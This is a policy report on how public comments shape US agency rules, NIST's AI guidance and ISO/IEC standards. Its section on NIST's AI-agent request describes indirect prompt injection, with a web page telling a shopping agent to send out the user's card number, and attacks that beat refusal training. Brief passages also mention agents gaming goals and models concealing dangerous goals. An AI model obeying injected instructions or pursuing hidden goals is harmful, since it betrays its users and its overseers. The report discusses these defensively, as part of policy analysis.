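### From the docket to the courtroom

Each rule has a docket, a public file that holds the proposal, the evidence behind it and the comments. *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (Pierce, 2015) says the agency must identify in its proposal any data or analysis on which the final rule will rest, so a commenter can check the agency's figures. This also gives staff a reason to finish quickly, because if an important new study appears after the proposal and the agency wants to use it, the agency may have to publish a supplemental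 proposal and take comments again.

After the comment period closes, staff or contractors set aside duplicates, split longer letters into separate points and group the points by the part of the proposal they address. A 40-page letter may become 30 entries under 30 headings, each grouped with other people's comments on the same passage. Most dockets are small enough for people to read in full. The Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on internet regulation in 2017, but Corcoran (2023) notes that the average rule still attracts a number much closer to what agencies received before they took comments online.

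The agency then replies to the comments. A final rule must include a statement of its basis and purpose, and Pierce explains that courts expect this statement to respond adequately to every well-supported criticism of the proposal. Many agencies put their replies in the introduction to the final rule, and EPA also publishes them in a separate response document. The usual test of a significant comment comes from an appeals court decision, *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977). The comment must be relevant to the agency's decision if true, and accepting it must require a change to the proposal. A letter that only states opposition to the rule doesn't meet that test.

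Someone harmed by the rule may then sue. The judges decide whether the agency considered the commenter's point and explained itself reasonably, not whether the commenter was right. If the agency failed to do so, they can strike down the rule or send it back. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers had criticised the tests behind EPA's limits on dust from new plants. The court sent the limits back, partly because EPA had not answered those criticisms. EPA then answered them, and the same court upheld the limits in 1975.

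### Why a documented objection carries weight

Suppose an agency proposes requiring developers of hiring software to test it on 500 ordinary job applications. One commenter calls the test far too weak. Another reports that five products passed the test but lost 12 to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the applications contained typing mistakes. This commenter attaches the data and proposes wording that would add applications with such mistakes to the test.

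The agency can answer the first comment in one sentence. To reject the second, it has to show that the measurements are wrong or irrelevant, or explain why it accepts the loss of accuracy. Either response takes work and gives opponents a written explanation to challenge in court. Changing the test may be easier, provided the proposal gave enough warning that the test might change.

However, this pressure depends on somebody being able to sue. Pierce notes that courts always let a regulated firm challenge a rule that costs it money, but often turn away people who would have benefited from a rule the agency decided not to issue. Agencies therefore have more reason to worry about a company's objection than about a patient group's. The threat of a lawsuit is real. *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists three Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules that appeals courts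 struck down between 2011 and 2024. A research institute will seldom be able to sue on its own account, but its unanswered objection stays in the docket, and a party that can sue may usually rely on it.

### Which requests succeed

In a study for the Mercatus Center, Stuart Shapiro divided the comments on 12 rules from seven agencies into 708 separate issues. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million. The agencies made a change on 42% of the issues. They agreed to 54% of requests to clarify the wording and 38% of requests to change the substance. Economic arguments succeeded 29% of the time and legal ones 14%.

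Legal objections drew the longest replies from agencies but changed the rules least. An agency's lawyers are normally satisfied that it has the power to issue a rule before it publishes anything, and conceding the point might mean giving up the whole rule, so they write a long defence for any judges who review it. A long reply is therefore not a sign that the comment succeeded. When several commenters raised the same issue, agencies wrote more about it but were no more likely to change the rule.

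Some of the clarifications that agencies grant matter a good deal. If a proposed AI rule puts duties on "the developer", a commenter may ask whether that includes a company that retrains somebody else's model. The agency's answer determines whether such companies have to comply.

Shapiro also found that agencies rejected requests for stricter rules about as often as requests for looser ones (65% and 59%). This is compatible with the finding that 83% of the significant changes to EPA's air-toxics rules weakened them. Industry sent 81% of the comments on those rules, so the number of its requests could account for much of the result. Suppose commenters make 100 substantive requests, 80 for a looser rule and 20 for a stricter one. If the agency grants 41% of the first group and 35% of the second, the highest rates that Shapiro's figures allow, it makes about 33 changes that weaken the rule and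 seven that strengthen it. More than four-fifths of the changes then weaken the rule.

Twelve rules are a small sample, and all of them were large enough for Congress and the press to watch. Agencies may behave differently on rules that get less attention.

### Who succeeds

An older study of a wider set of rules, Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), did find that the commenter's identity mattered. It examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules. Business influence also grew as businesses' share of the comments rose, which suggests that companies do best when few others comment. However, this statistical association can't rule out the possibility that businesses comment more on rules the agency is already inclined to relax.

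Large numbers of identical letters achieve little by themselves. Researchers at George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center compared 720 mass comment campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organisations on 21 rules that EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. Campaign letters averaged 223 words and mostly expressed support or opposition. EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' comments, but it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times on average and to each campaign three times.

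The researchers then checked whether the final rules matched what commenters had asked for on five points: which businesses and substances the rule covered, what it required businesses to achieve, its deadlines, and its monitoring and reporting duties. Requests from organisations matched the outcome 42% of the time, compared with 26% for campaigns. Part of this gap may arise because campaigns mostly wanted stricter rules, while regulated companies often wanted lighter compliance duties or more time, and an agency can grant an extra six months without reopening its analysis. Campaigns can also have effects that this comparison would miss. For example, supportive letters kept Congress from blocking the Do Not Call rule.

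Du and colleagues collected 6,621 letters to the SEC, which regulates US financial markets, about 25 corporate governance rules it finalised between 2007 and 2023. They left out more than 400,000 form letters. Using a language model and manual checks, they identified 49 substantive changes between the proposed and final rules. The SEC's footnotes cite the letters for and against each change, so the researchers could count how often each letter was cited for a change and subtract how often it was cited against one.

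One of the rules set how long executives had to wait before trading their company's shares under a new trading plan. The SEC proposed 120 days. Chevron, FedEx and other companies called that too long, while the AFL-CIO (a federation of trade unions) and a group representing large investors supported a longer wait. The final rule allowed trading after 90 days in some cases, so each company's letter gained a point and each opposing letter lost one.

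| Who wrote the letter | Letters | Average length in words | Share favouring managers | Average net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and legal consulting firms | 197 | 3,137 | 77% | 0.34 |
| Listed companies | 327 | 2,186 | 96% | 0.24 |
| Academics | 188 | 5,091 | 29% | −0.10 |

Academics wrote the longest letters, but only trade unions had worse results. Du and colleagues found that a company's letter scored 0.354 points higher than an academic's, or about one extra favourable change for every three letters, after adjusting for the rule and for each letter's length and sophistication. The language model had scored sophistication from 1 to 10, based on evidence, expertise, clarity and engagement with the proposal. More sophisticated letters had better results overall, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for who had written them. Their suggested explanation is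 that regulators give more weight to commenters who can afford to sue.

The score may overstate companies' influence. Of the 49 changes, 28 favoured managers and 13 favoured shareholders. If the SEC had ignored every letter and cited both sides each time, letters favouring managers would still have scored higher. Nearly all the companies' letters favoured managers and most of the academics' did not, so comparing the two groups' scores partly measures which side the SEC's changes favoured.

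Du and colleagues reply that the SEC cannot simply have been making changes it had planned from the start. When a final rule contained a change that favoured managers and cited a company's letter in support, that company's shares fell by about 0.7% over three days, while the shares of companies without such a success rose by about 0.7%. Prices should have moved less if investors had expected the SEC to retreat, so the changes surprised them. But changes that SEC staff had privately planned would have surprised investors too. The researchers do not claim that the letters alone caused the changes, since the same companies may also have lobbied in private.

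The studies suggest that agencies respond more to detailed comments than to large numbers of letters, and that they often grant limited requests. The evidence that agencies favour business is fairly consistent, but nobody has cleanly separated the effect of a company's arguments from the effects of its lawyers, its private meetings and the number of requests it makes.

### A rule on medical AI, written and then undone

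The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software hospitals use to keep patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since 2023 ONC has imposed and then removed a requirement to disclose how AI tools inside that software work, taking public comments each time.

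The first rule, HTI-1, appeared in the Federal Register in January 2024. It covered predictive tools, which is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to support decisions, for example by warning that a patient may be developing sepsis. Developers had to give users 31 facts about each tool, including who paid for it, what data it had learned from and how well it performed. ONC called this list a "model card". Developers also had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks.

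ONC narrowed the set of tools a developer is responsible for between the proposal and the final rule. The 2023 proposal covered software that could "enable or interface with" a predictive tool. If a hospital bought its records system from one company and a sepsis alert from another, the records company could have had duties for a model it had never seen. The final rule covers only tools that the developer supplies as part of its certified product. *Decision support*, ONC's guidance on the rule, defines these as tools the developer has explicitly offered to its customers, whoever built them. *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), a commentary by health lawyers, says another company's tool is not covered merely because it delivers its results through the certified software.

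This looks like a technical correction. *Unveiling Progress*, a comparison of the two texts by the health software certifier Drummond Group, argues that a records company would struggle to manage the risks of somebody else's tool and that the hospital or the tool's maker should do it. ONC retreated only in part, since it also lengthened the list of facts that developers had to disclose, according to the lawyers' commentary. It dropped links that take a clinician to reference material, another kind of decision support, according to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), but those links make no predictions.

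The evidence that comments caused the narrower scope reaches level 2 on the five-level scale, because the text moved in the direction that records companies wanted. In Electronic Health Reporter, the EHR Association acknowledged the narrower scope but complained that the deadlines were still too short. The companies shared an interest in the change, so it can't be credited to any single letter, and ONC's staff could have spotted the problem themselves. Other claims of success are even weaker. AHIMA (2024), an association of health information professionals, listed final provisions that it had supported, but the list doesn't separate provisions that ONC might have dropped without AHIMA's support from those that were never in doubt.

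The second rule, HTI-5, came after the change of government. ONC's summary of the December 2025 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. One of the revisions would abolish the model cards. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule, which ONC issued in October 2026, removes 14 criteria and revises seven. It still abolishes the model cards, effective at the end of December 2026.

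A large majority of the comments on the model cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule. ONC replied that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination. Some commenters had argued that the cards' main readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor such tools, not clinicians. Evidence that clinicians rarely opened the cards does little to answer this argument. A court could consider whether ONC had addressed the argument adequately, but would not weigh the number of people who had made it.

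Comments may have done more to save the other criteria. The final rule removes 20 fewer criteria than ONC had proposed, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back. ONC also postponed its decision on changes to the rules against withholding health data. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the delay and said that ONC had taken up recommendations the association and others had made "both before and during the rulemaking process", and had dropped some proposals that worried the association. This is again level 2 evidence, and the association has an interest in telling its members that it succeeded. Any changes it won before December 2025 were already in the proposal, so comparing the proposal with the final rule would not reveal them.

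Removing the model cards was more a political decision than a technical one. A technical correction keeps a rule's purpose but changes how the rule pursues it, usually because somebody has pointed out a fact the drafters missed. The narrower scope of HTI-1 fits that description. In HTI-5, ONC gave up the purpose, and the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ties its changes to two of President Trump's orders on deregulation. ONC also gave a factual reason, so better data on who used the cards might have made the decision harder to defend. But a commenter was much more likely to save a certification criterion that hospitals relied on than to persuade the new administration to keep a disclosure duty it had set out to abolish.

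### When comments come too late or not at all

Some rules take effect before anyone can comment. The Commerce Department issued its January 2025 export rule on advanced chips and model weights this way, and gave the public until 15 May to respond. On 13 May, after people had spent four months preparing evidence on how to improve the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it.

Repeals normally need a proposal and a comment period, just as new rules do. But in April 2025, under a presidential memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, agencies were told to skip both for rules they judged plainly unlawful, wherever the law's "good cause" exception allowed it. A commenter whose evidence helped to create a rule may therefore get no formal chance to defend it, and can then only support a lawsuit arguing that the agency had no good cause.

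Elections can also end proposals, because a new administration may withdraw rules that its predecessor proposed but did not finalise. Comments on those rules can then no longer affect them, though commenters can reuse their evidence if a later administration returns to the subject.

State agencies also write rules on AI, and the federal findings may not apply to them. An article published by the Cato Institute examined 1,707 New Jersey regulations from two periods, 1998–1999 and 2006–2007, and found that the state's agencies were largely unaffected by the procedural requirements meant to constrain them. If state courts are less likely than federal courts to strike down a rule because the agency didn't answer a comment, a documented objection gives the commenter much less leverage.

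### Comments that AI writes and sorts

Automated commenting predates today's language models. The New York attorney general's office reported in 2021 that a single college student used software to file more than 7.7 million of the comments in the 2017 internet proceeding, under invented names. Staff could set most such comments aside because they repeated one another or contained little substance.

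Language models remove that shortcut, because someone can now generate a thousand letters that differ in wording, raise different objections, and cite sources that may not exist. The duty to respond depends on a comment's content, so an agency can't dismiss a sound objection just because a model wrote it. The agency has to find the sound objections among the rest and check their evidence, which takes far more work than generating the letters.

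AI could help small organisations write the kind of comment that agencies take seriously. The SEC study gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough, because a letter's sophistication made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for who wrote it. As polished letters become easier to produce, agency staff may rely even more on names they recognise. A little-known researcher would then need to offer something that a model can't generate from the proposal alone, such as new measurements with data the agency can check.

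Agencies also have reason to use AI, which can group thousands of comments by subject in minutes. But it may file an unusual finding under a common heading. A comment that reports a specific failure in a proposed test might be grouped under "commenters had concerns about testing" and never reach the specialist who would have recognised its importance. Fan and Yao's software made a comparable mistake with the rules themselves when it labelled real changes in EPA's obligations as mere edits.

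An agency could also have an AI model draft its replies to comments. A court would still compare the objection with the answer in the final rule. If a fluent reply overlooked the researcher's measurements and someone with the right to sue noticed, the rule would be about as vulnerable in court as if the agency had not replied.

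## NIST: from request for information to final guidance

NIST's advice on AI is not binding, so the legal rules that protect commenters in US rulemaking don't apply to it. NIST has no duty to answer objections, and outsiders can't threaten to sue if it ignores them. But NIST can accept a good suggestion late in the process without publishing a new proposal.

NIST's best-documented AI project is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST published two drafts and the comments on both, so anyone can compare what outsiders asked for with what changed. It published no replies to individual comments, so most attributions can't be rated above level 3 on the five-level scale.

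### From request to final text

Congress ordered NIST to develop an AI risk management framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST opened the process in July 2021 with a request for information in the Federal Register, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). In its announcement, NIST (2021) promised a "consensus-driven, collaborative process", though nobody outside NIST would have a vote. It asked for replies by September and planned a workshop for October. It published a short concept paper in December.

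NIST released the first full draft in March 2022 and held a second workshop at the end of that month. NIST's *Initial Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), an email bulletin, set 29 April as the deadline for comments. The second draft came out in August. Comments were due by 29 September, and a third workshop followed in October. NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, as EPIC's *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reported.

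NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists 90 submissions, about 42 of them from companies and trade associations, 26 from individuals, and the other 22 from universities, research institutes, professional bodies and government agencies. *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists 76, including several from civil liberties groups that are not on the earlier list. Two organisations concerned with extreme risks from AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, commented on the first draft but not the second. A group of researchers at UC Berkeley and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, commented at all four stages.

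### Technical and socio-technical characteristics

The first draft sorted the qualities of a trustworthy AI system into three groups. Accuracy, reliability, robustness and security were "technical characteristics", which developers control directly and can measure with standard methods. Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias were "socio-technical characteristics", which NIST thought no automated process could yet measure. Fairness, accountability and transparency were "guiding principles". A company could easily conclude from this grouping that safety, unlike robustness, was a matter of opinion.

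The Berkeley group's *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) argued that all three categories were socio-technical, because somebody has to choose how to measure each quality and what score is acceptable. It suggested that the categories might not be helpful, and asked NIST to at least note that all of them involve human judgement. The Responsible AI Institute (RAII) had tried applying the categories to real uses of AI and doubted that the distinction added anything. It also worried that readers would overlook how the qualities depend on one another.

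Other commenters accepted the scheme. In *Comments on 1st Draft of the AI RMF*, Madry praised the taxonomy but had two reservations. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) asked NIST to add misuse as another socio-technical characteristic, which would have kept the category in place.

The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), replaced the three groups with a single list of seven characteristics. A sentence about human judgement that had applied only to the socio-technical group now applied to the whole list. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) thanked NIST for removing the "confusing split".

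The evidence that comments caused this change reaches level 2. NIST made the change Barrett and colleagues had asked for, but it reused a sentence it had already written, and at least one other commenter had made the same objection.

### Alignment with ISO risk standards

ITI wanted NIST to align the framework with ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk that was then in its final draft. Companies using both documents would otherwise have to work with two vocabularies. ITI asked NIST to publish a table matching its terms to ISO's if it would not adopt ISO's terms.

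ITI and Amazon Web Services each sketched such a table. ITI put the identification and analysis of risks under the framework's "measure" function, while Amazon put them under "map", so companies following the two versions would look for risks at different points in NIST's process.

NIST kept its own structure of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. On the day it released the framework, it published a table matching them to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, so ITI got its second choice. This too is fairly weak level 2 evidence, because Amazon's submission made a similar recommendation and NIST had already invited people to contribute such "crosswalks" in its second draft. The framework's definition of risk also comes from an ISO standard, but NIST had adopted it before ITI wrote this letter.

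Since the concept paper, ITI had been asking for a bigger change, a fifth function called "respond" for dealing with incidents such as a security breach or a decline in a model's performance. ITI acknowledged that this would significantly alter the framework's structure. NIST did not add the function and left incident response inside "manage".

ITI had much more success with individual sentences. It feared that people would treat unmeasured risks as large, so it asked NIST to write that being unable to measure a risk "does not imply that an AI system poses high or infinite risk". NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the final framework, contains nearly the same sentence, but it ends with "either a high or low risk". This wording gives companies the protection ITI wanted, but it also keeps them from claiming that a risk must be small because nobody has measured it.

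NIST treated another of ITI's requests in much the same way. ITI wanted the framework to distinguish systems that affect people from those that do not, such as systems that analyse weather data. NIST added a paragraph saying that systems which deal only with other machines and learn from non-sensitive data may deserve lower priority at first, but warned that they can still affect people's safety indirectly.

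The Berkeley group also got NIST to make several edits between the second draft and the final text. The table lists them alongside ITI's sentence on unmeasured risk. The final wording comes from *Framing Risk* and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter on the four functions.

| Who asked | Second draft | Final text | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Nothing on what an unmeasured risk implies | It implies neither a high nor a low risk | 3 |
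| UC Berkeley | The "deployed product" is shown to be safe | The system "to be deployed" is shown to be safe | 3 |
| UC Berkeley | Organisations measure the most significant risks | They measure the risks they have identified, starting with the most significant | 2 |
| UC Berkeley | Organisations "will want to" track emergent risks | Their risk management "will be enhanced by" tracking them | 3 |

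The level 3 ratings assume that no other submission contained the same wording, but trade associations with overlapping members may well send similar letters. The ratings also don't measure importance. The change on emergent risks follows Berkeley's suggested wording almost exactly but gives no one anything new to do. The phrase "to be deployed" matters much more, because a company following the earlier version could have released a system first and tested its safety afterwards.

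These edits suggest that a commenter could still get a sentence added or corrected four months before publication. Larger structural changes came earlier, after the first draft.

### Unacceptable risk and when to stop

In the concept paper, NIST told organisations to consider "catastrophic risks to society" and the need to keep ever more powerful AI systems aligned with human intentions. In *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, the Berkeley researchers Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) had already urged NIST to cover global catastrophic risks. But NIST left the concept paper's passage out of the first draft.

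Three groups of safety researchers asked NIST to restore it. Schuett and Anderljung, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed returning to the original text and pointed out that NIST's own guide to assessing security risks already included "catastrophic adverse effects" on its scale. Barrett and colleagues cited the same precedent. They also asked NIST to expand a passage on whether an organisation should build a system at all, and to encourage organisations to avoid systems that posed unacceptable risks. The Future of Life Institute went furthest, asking NIST to define a class of unacceptable risks that might justify a ban and to give clear guidance on when to stop development.

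NIST's second draft added a sentence saying that where a system presented the highest risk, for instance because catastrophic risks were present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation had sufficiently mitigated them. UC Berkeley asked NIST to keep the sentence. The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties organisation, wanted more guidance on whether to build AI systems at all, including advice on considering alternatives that don't use AI.

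The sentence survived into version 1.0 with two important changes.

| | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop | The system presents "the highest risk" | The system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| When to resume | Risks are sufficiently "mitigated" | Risks are sufficiently "managed" |

"Unacceptable" is clearer than "highest", because every company has a highest-risk system, even if all its systems are harmless. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, so the organisation also decides when the sentence applies. "Managed" is looser than "mitigated", because the second draft's options for responding to a risk included transferring or accepting it. A company could therefore argue that it had managed a catastrophic risk without reducing it.

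The evidence that safety researchers got the sentence added is level 2. All three groups had asked for more on catastrophic risk or on avoiding and stopping dangerous systems, and NIST moved in that direction. But NIST's staff had written about catastrophic risk before these letters on the draft, so they may have intended to bring it back anyway. NIST did not adopt the Future of Life Institute's class of prohibited risks or restore the concept paper's wording on alignment.

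Berkeley's request to keep the sentence can't be rated without an account from NIST's staff.

### Later guidance and a change of government

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NIST several more documents to write. One was a generative AI companion to the framework, covering systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST published a draft in April 2024 with more than 400 suggested actions, and a final version in July with just over 200. NIST received comments between the two versions, but the shorter list is only level 1 evidence that those comments caused the cut.

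NIST's AI Safety Institute, created during the same period, wrote guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of powerful models. It issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The second draft added appendices on biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and gave more prominence to marginal risk, an idea that Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues had proposed for open-weight models. NIST may have taken the idea directly from their work or from NTIA, another part of the Commerce Department, which had already used it in its own report.

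President Trump revoked Biden's order five days after the second draft came out, with nearly two months left in the draft's comment period. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later, the administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

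Some of the affected material had come through NIST's consultations. Barrett and colleagues had asked where environmental harm belonged in the first draft. NIST added it to the examples of harm in the second draft, and UC Berkeley thanked NIST for the change. EPIC, a privacy organisation, had welcomed NIST's broader treatment of risks to racial equity. The final framework recommends that organisations prioritise diversity and inclusion in their risk work and assess the environmental impact of training models. By August 2026, NIST had posted a notice on its website that it was updating version 1.0. The Action Plan put its instruction under a heading about free speech and American values and did not identify a technical error, so better measurements of environmental harm would have done little to defend the material.

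NIST continued its technical work under the new administration. In January 2026 it published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs a standard set of test questions and scores the answers. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, so researchers who had found flaws in existing tests could comment on specific practices.

In 2025, NIST also began a pilot to involve outsiders in standards before a committee takes them up. It gathers comments on an outline, writes an early text called a "zero draft", and offers the draft to a standards organisation as a starting point. The first subjects included documentation for models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems. Researchers can comment without joining a national committee or paying a fee. The standards organisation can still rewrite or reject the text, so a test included in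 a zero draft may not reach the final standard.

### The request for information on AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as sending emails or running code, with little supervision. In January 2026 NIST asked for evidence on how to secure agents, in docket NIST-2025-0035. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March, and lists about 70 of the organisations that filed them. About 40 were companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Another 13 or so were industry associations, and only five were university research groups.

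Filers most often asked NIST to extend its existing guidance instead of creating a separate regime for agents. Many wanted an "overlay", a supplement that adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular technology. They also broadly agreed that the main threat was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an attacker might use a web page to instruct a shopping agent to send its user's card number elsewhere.

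Several filers argued that training a model to refuse such instructions is not enough. The Foundation for American Innovation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited attacks that adapted to the defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. Filers including Perplexity and CrowdStrike therefore wanted at least one fixed control outside the model, such as a program that blocks every payment the user has not approved, regardless of the model's output. Many also recommended giving agents as few permissions as possible, running them in isolated environments, and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences.

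Filers agreed less on how to identify agents. Okta wanted each agent to have its own digital identity, and GoDaddy proposed a naming service built on internet domains. Both sell related services. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that NIST's choice could give the chosen design's owner a lasting advantage, since courts, insurers and government buyers may come to expect companies to follow NIST's voluntary guidance. But they think one company is unlikely to dominate the process, because the filers work on so many different parts of the technology.

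In June 2026, Wallsten and Oh Lam still described NIST's guidance on agents as under development. It will be hard to credit commenters with the guidance's main features, because NIST had begun publishing work on agents before most of the comments arrived. It proposed security overlays for AI, including two for agents, in August 2025 and published a paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. A more specific contribution would be easier to trace, such as Princeton researchers' argument that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, or the ways they proposed to evaluate this.

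In the request, NIST also continued to raise some of AI safety researchers' concerns after the change of government, but as security questions. It asked about agents that cause harm without being attacked, either because they have the wrong objectives or because they satisfy the literal wording of a goal in a way nobody intended. UC Berkeley had raised the second problem in 2022, when it asked NIST to have organisations consider what perverse behaviour an objective might encourage.

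### When evidence was decisive in cryptography

NIST also sets standards for cryptography, where a single published attack has ended a leading candidate's chances of becoming a standard. In 2016 it invited researchers to submit encryption and digital signature methods that could withstand attacks by a quantum computer. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round and encouraged everyone to try to break them.

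One signature method, Rainbow, had reached the final group when Ward Beullens (2022) published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His attack recovered a secret key at Rainbow's lowest security level in 53 hours on average. NIST did not select Rainbow. In July 2022 it kept an encryption method called SIKE for further study, but within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure, and it was no longer a candidate.

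Warnings about Dual_EC, a random-number generator that NIST standardised in June 2006, had much less effect. Encryption software uses such generators to produce secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. At each step it takes a secret number *t*, outputs most of the digits of *t*Q (Q added to itself *t* times), and derives its next secret number from *t*P.

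Working backwards from *t*Q to *t* is impractical. But suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person can multiply the published point by *d*:

*d*(*t*Q) = *t*(*d*Q) = *t*P

This reveals the next secret, and therefore all later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each point, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, supplied P and Q. In 2004 the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked where Q had come from, and learned that the NSA had rejected a more open way of generating it. Early in 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that Dual_EC's output was not quite random. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible trapdoor at a conference in August 2007. NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard and did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after press reports based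 on Edward Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST removed it in 2015.

The mathematics of the 2007 warning was as sound as that of the attack on Rainbow. But anyone could run Beullens's attack and see a broken key, while Shumow and Ferguson could prove only that *d* existed, not that anybody knew it. The burden of proof also differed. In the competition, designers had to convince NIST that their methods were secure, so a practical attack was enough to eliminate one. With Dual_EC, critics had to overturn a published standard that a trusted agency had backed. NIST could have dropped Dual_EC with fairly little disruption, since the same standard contained three other generators.

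Evidence about AI can resemble either case. If a researcher breaks a proposed defence against prompt injection and releases the code, NIST staff can repeat the attack. A researcher who shows that a model could be concealing a dangerous goal, but has not found one that does, is closer to Shumow and Ferguson's position. NIST's AI guidance has no equivalent of the competition's rules, so even a successful attack does not oblige NIST to withdraw a defence it recommends.

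## ISO and IEC committees: who votes, who edits and when text closes

At ISO and IEC, experts write the text, but national standards bodies vote on it, with one vote per country. A researcher therefore has to convince the experts that a proposal is sound, and may also need a national body willing to vote for it. NIST's staff, by contrast, can accept a good suggestion on their own authority.

### How an individual gets in

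Most people start by joining a mirror committee, the domestic group where a national body settles its country's position on an international committee's work. The national body can then appoint a member as an expert to a working group, which drafts the text. These experts act independently, so a German expert may argue against the German position. The comments and votes that DIN, the German national body, later submits represent Germany.

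An organisation can apply to become a liaison instead. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a category A liaison follows the work of the whole committee, may propose new standards and may nominate experts, who can lead projects. It must be a non-profit body with members worldwide or across a broad region, which rules out many small research institutes. Category C has looser conditions, but a category C liaison can join only one working group, and its representatives cannot lead projects. Either kind of liaison needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote.

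The convenor, who chairs a working group, may also invite a guest to attend up to two meetings. That could suit a researcher with one important finding to present. A national body or a liaison must appoint anyone who wants to attend more.

### What each stage still allows

ISO and IEC have had a single rulebook since 5 October 2026, which ISO announced in a letter to its members (ISO, 2026). The table gives the main stages. "Participating members" are national bodies that have committed to vote and contribute. Other national bodies may join a committee as observers, and every national body may vote on a draft International Standard and a final draft.

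| Stage | Time | Approval | What comments can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work item | Up to 24 months | Simple majority of participating members voting | The need for a standard, its scope and outline |
| New work item proposal | 12-week ballot, sometimes 8 | Two-thirds of participating members voting; in large committees, five must also supply experts | Whether the project starts, and who drafts it |
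| Working draft | No fixed length | Consensus in the working group | Anything within the agreed scope |
| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks a round | Chair judges consensus; two-thirds can settle a doubt | Any technical point |
| Draft International Standard | 12-week ballot | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Technical points, though changes require a further ballot |
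| Final draft | 6-week ballot | Same as above | Only errors made in preparing the draft |
| Publication | Up to 6 weeks | No vote | Only errors |
| Periodic review | Within 5 years of a first edition | Committee decision | Anything, if the committee opens a full revision |

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year. They also cancel a project that has not reached the draft International Standard stage six months before the limit, so a comment that would require another round of drafting is harder to accept in the third year than in the first.

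A minority of less than a third can block a draft International Standard, because the draft needs two-thirds approval from the participating members voting and also fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 32 participating members vote and nobody else does, nine objections (28%) defeat the draft even though 23 members (72%) approve it. Abstentions and objections without a technical comment are not counted.

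A national body can't vote yes on the condition that a clause is changed. If it insists on the change, it has to vote no and give a technical reason. A researcher's measurements can supply that reason, and the committee must then try to resolve the objection. At the committee-draft stage, votes are counted only if the chair doubts that there is consensus. The chair looks for "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned, and may decide to proceed despite it.

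Some AI documents take a shorter route as Technical Specifications, which committees use for subjects that are still developing. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, but it needs only a working draft and then an eight-week ballot, in which two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it. The committee draft is optional and there is no draft International Standard, so outsiders may never see a public draft.

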